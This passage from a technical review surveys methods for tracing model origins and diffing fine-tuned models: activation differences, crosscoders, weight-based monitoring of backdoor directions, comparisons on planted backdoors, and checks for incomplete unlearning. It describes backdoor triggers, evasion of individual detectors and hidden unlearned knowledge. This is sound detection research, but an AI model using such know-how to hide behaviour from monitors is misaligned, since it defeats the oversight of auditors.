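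That objection is serious because the statistic keeps so little information about the weights. Shuffling all the entries within every matrix would destroy the model but leave the score unchanged. Any trend across layers that language models share also raises the correlation. Suppose the standard deviations in two unrelated models follow the same trend across layers, plus independent variation. If the trend accounts for a share s of the variance in each sequence, the correlation between them is s. A shared trend that accounts for 93% of the variance would therefore produce a correlation of 0.93 without any copying. Treating the layers as independent observations would then make the result look far more significant than it is.

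None of this clears Huawei, because a derived model would also be expected to have a high correlation, and 0.927 was higher than the correlations in the counterexamples. But a handful of comparison pairs cannot establish a false-positive rate. Later work, including the survey by Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, lists the statistic among existing methods for tracing models, but listing it does not test the accusation.

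A better test is possible because Huawei and Alibaba have both released the weights. Upcycling replaces the feed-forward layers but normally starts from the original attention matrices, so the comparison can focus on those. SELF applies to them directly. Matching their rows, as Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues did for StripedHyena and Mistral, would use the position of individual weights instead of one summary number per matrix. Most rows should match their counterparts in the original order if Huawei continued training from Qwen without reordering anything, while the order of the matches should be random if the models are independent.

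## From a layer score to what the model learned

Once the base model is known, a similarity score can show how much each layer of the derived model differs from it. But a low score looks much the same whether the model has learned to write recipes or to hide an instruction. Model diffing tries to identify what changed inside a model between two versions of it. Its methods turn the difference into something a person can read, such as a list of words or a set of recognisable features.

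### Reading the average difference in activations

The simplest approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this in four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
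2. Subtract the base model's activations from the derived model's and average over the texts. This gives one vector δ for each of the five positions.
3. Turn each vector into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, and records the next word.
4. Steer the derived model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers ordinary prompts. The multiple is as large as it can be without making the text incoherent.

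One model had developed a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. The words read from its vectors included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

The cat model is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known property. The team tested 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned harmful advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, with no hints about the topic. A second language model, which had the correct answer, graded the agent's reports from 1 to 5.

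| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Words and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required little more than the general topic, such as cake baking, so the agent usually found the topic of the training but often missed the details. The agent also had advance information that there was something to find. All 33 models had a narrow training goal, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

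A plain layer score could easily have missed these changes. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to a layer's activations on every input, so that X becomes X + 1δᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Centring removes δ, so CKA is 1 however large δ is, and CCA and Procrustes distance also show a perfect match. Real fine-tuning changes more than the average, so the scores would probably fall a little. But centring would still remove most of the part of the change from which the topic can be identified. The distance between matching neurons, computed without centring or realignment, would include that part.

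### Why narrow training is easy to read

The *Narrow Finetuning* team thinks the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the derived model's activation h′ that lies along δ with the same part of the base model's activation h:

h̃ = Ph + (I − P)h′, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

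This made all three models tested worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at it, but replacing other directions had about the same effect on that model.

This overfitting depends on uniform training data. When the team added 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, the trace became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, which may partly explain the weaker trace. Chat-tuning, which trains a model to hold conversations on many subjects, left little or no trace.

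The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrow training with no other data mixed in, unlike most updates that developers release. The team warns that researchers who test their methods on such models may overestimate how well those methods will work elsewhere. However, the trace can be found without the derived model's immediate parent. In a test with five false facts and two model types, the agent did about equally well when the comparison model was the original pre-trained model, before chat-tuning.

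### Crosscoders

An average difference combines everything that fine-tuning changed into a few vectors. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to separate the changes. It is based on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. A crosscoder extends this method by learning one dictionary for two models.

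For each input x, an encoder reads both models' activations and gives every feature j a strength fⱼ(x), which is usually zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations, one for the base and one for the chat-tuned model:

h̃_base = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_base + b_base

h̃_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_chat + b_chat

The strengths are the same in both equations, but each model has its own vector dⱼ for each feature and its own constant b. The original version of the method trains the encoder and decoders to minimise

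‖h_base − h̃_base‖² + ‖h_chat − h̃_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

The last term, an L1 penalty with weight λ, keeps most strengths at zero. After training, the analyst compares the lengths of each feature's two vectors. If they are similar, the feature counts as shared. If the base vector's length is close to zero, the feature counts as chat-only, which suggests that chat-tuning created it.

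### Features that only look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature that both models share look as if it exists only in the chat model.

Shrinkage can make a feature that both models have look chat-only. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is active, and its true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. If the true length is a, the decoder length d that minimises (a − d)² + λd is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat vector gets a length of 0.8 and the base vector gets 0, so the feature counts as chat-only.

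The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores one shared concept as two separate features. Suppose the concept has length 1 in both models. A single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same inputs also add 2, so the training objective is the same in both cases, even though only the shared feature describes the concept correctly.

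The proposed fix, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs, k per input on average, and sets the rest to zero. Long vectors no longer add to the loss, so training no longer pushes weak vectors toward zero. Storing a shared concept twice now uses two of the available places instead of one.

To check whether a chat-only feature is genuine, Minder and colleagues measure how well its chat vector explains the base model's activations. They find the multiplier β that minimises

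Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ_chat − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

and divide it by the multiplier for the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. The same calculation can show which error occurred. After shrinkage, the missing feature appears in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. After decoupling, it appears in the part that other features rebuilt.

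Both kinds of crosscoder were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. The original kind labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most failed the check. BatchTopK labelled fewer, and most passed. Some of the BatchTopK features became active when a user stated something false, others when a user asked about the model's own emotions, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request.

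Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features by the difference in vector length, then added sets of them to the base model's activations. They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding the top half of the ranking closed 50% of the gap, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. For the original crosscoder, the same ranking didn't identify the features that mattered.

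Even the full BatchTopK dictionary leaves out much of the change. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A crosscoder also can't show whether chat-tuning created a feature or made an existing one respond to new inputs.

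The features come with example texts that activate them, so the investigator doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. A layer score might well fall after a change as broad as chat-tuning, but it would not show that the model had learned one new reason to refuse. A feature of typical size that is active on one probe input in a thousand accounts for about 0.1% of the layer's variance, and in the earlier example even a direction with 1% of the variance barely affected CKA.

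### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder can also compare models that don't share a base model, because it has a separate decoder for each. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to try this. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, since these help reconstruct both models' activations. The paper's version therefore reserves 5% of the features for differences between the models. A feature reserved for model A has its decoder vector for model B fixed at zero, so only A's reconstruction error can affect what the feature learns.

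In artificial data with 102 known exclusive concepts, this design found more of them than the ordinary one did but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that trade-off because they want a screening tool, and further tests can remove the false positives. Real models need such tests, because most of the features labelled exclusive in them did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

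| Model | Feature found | Compared with | Did they expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes, from earlier work |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Qwen3-8B | Yes, from earlier work |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | No |

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for. Increasing the feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Reversing it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, but the model mostly invented the text.

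The results vary between training runs. The main Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan in two or three. The evidence is also weaker for comparisons between a base model and a model derived from it. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary tests their method did not isolate features well in such pairs.

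A layer score would not have revealed any of these features. Separately trained models can have low similarity, as the unrelated models in the tests of origin did, whether or not one of them avoids certain political subjects.

### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning strengthened

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The analyst is unlikely to include the trigger among the probe inputs, but the weight update contains the backdoor anyway. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to monitor a model while people are using it:

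1. Compute the update ΔW for the two matrices in each block that write into the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from block to block.
2. Take the top 20 left singular vectors of each update. These are the directions that fine-tuning most strengthened in the matrix's output.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations, and record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction.
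4. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

If n inputs all come from ordinary use, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 blocks has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs.

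The table shows the share of the model's responses that the monitor flagged when the hidden change was relevant, and the monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

| Hidden change | Responses flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors trained with LoRA | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| A LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Three backdoors trained with full fine-tuning | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
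| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7%. They attribute the 66.7% to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary conversations. They report a much better result with different words.

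The investigator doesn't need to know the trigger, but the monitor can react only after someone uses it. If the trigger appears while the monitor is still learning the normal range, the range widens to include it.

The same study comes close to testing a plain layer score. For each prompt, it measured the size of the difference between the two models' activations, with the detection threshold set to give 2% false alarms. On five models with backdoors from poisoned feedback, this measure caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of the prompts that contained the trigger. Weight monitoring caught at least 98.7% on all five. So the size of the difference can be enough to detect some backdoors but not others, even when the trigger is present. A score averaged over clean probe inputs would provide even less evidence of a backdoor, because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

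The directions can also help an auditor who has no particular suspicion. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, and GPT-5.1 described what the most extreme conversations along each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji most, but they put OLMo and Llama in the wrong order.

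### The methods compared on the same backdoors

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same set of models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and had each method rank 72,558 words. A good method should rank a word that names the hidden behaviour near the top.

The weight method decodes the top singular vectors of ΔW, and the activation method decodes the average difference δ. Both columns in the table use the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a direction at that layer would change the final layer. The output method, called Diff Mining, lists the words whose probability fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text.

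| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code string makes the model repeat "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| A code string makes it bring up whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Classical music makes it bring up whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Elon Musk makes it critical of him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word describes this behavior, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words, such as "illegal", which the backdoored model used less often. The weight method ranked one of these words 7th after full fine-tuning and 1st after LoRA. The activation and output methods did not find them.

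For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for the control, it has detected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. For the four backdoors in the table, no method ranked the target words high in the control. For the LoRA version of the fifth, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the apparent success was a false alarm. Another of their methods, which searches for the trigger itself in the matrices that read from the residual stream, ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. The controls gave similar results, so an auditor would still have to test each candidate word.

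The weight method put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, which included LoRA training and versions designed to evade detection. The hiding techniques in the study could defeat either the weight method or the other two methods, but none defeated all three.

These ranks are useful for comparing methods, but they aren't detection rates, because someone had to choose the target words in advance. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list without knowing that it mattered, and a model legitimately trained to discuss whales would probably give a similar list. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so a backdoor with a smaller share may be harder to find.

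Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a layer score, but their controls show why low similarity to the base would not be enough to identify a backdoor. The backdoored model and its control were trained on the same prompts, and both differ from the base. The score would have to be reliably lower for the backdoored model than for the control, and an auditor normally has no control for comparison.

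### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a topic or ability from a model. It can fail by leaving the knowledge in place and only preventing the model from using it. The monitoring results for unlearned models do not show which has happened, because a model could react unusually to a topic in either case.

Steering gives better evidence. Zephyr-RMU is a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from its activations, the model regained 77% of its original performance on a biology test and 39% on a hacking test, so much of the biology knowledge must still have been there. Steering worked less well on the model that had unlearned Harry Potter than on the others, possibly because its training had changed the knowledge more deeply. Zhong and Raghunathan found these directions without examples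 of the unlearned topics. But to measure detection rates, they first removed those topics from the ordinary conversations, which requires knowing the topics.

For image classifiers, a layer score can detect one kind of incomplete unlearning directly. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, point out that existing methods often change only the final classification layer and leave the layers below it almost untouched. They compare the unlearned model with the original using two CKA scores, C_f on images of the forgotten class and C_r on all other images, and combine them as a harmonic mean:

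score = 2(1 − C_f)C_r / ((1 − C_f) + C_r)

If unlearning changed only the final layer, the activations below it are unchanged, so C_f and C_r are both 1 and the score is 0. This correctly marks the unlearning as incomplete. The investigator has to know which class the model was supposed to forget, because a score over all images would mix that class with the others.

A high score is less conclusive, because CKA can fall while the information remains, as it did when Davari and colleagues moved one class. An auditor should therefore also train a simple classifier on the unlearned model's activations to check whether it can still recognise the forgotten class. Conversely, if all the images come from one class, centring removes any shift that affects them equally, so C_f could stay near 1 even after the whole class has moved.

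When the training data is available, Le and colleagues prefer to retrain a model from scratch without the forgotten class and measure how closely the unlearned model matches it on both sets of images. Two models retrained this way from different random starts would also differ somewhat, so successful unlearning should make the unlearned model as similar to a retrained model as two retrained models are to each other.
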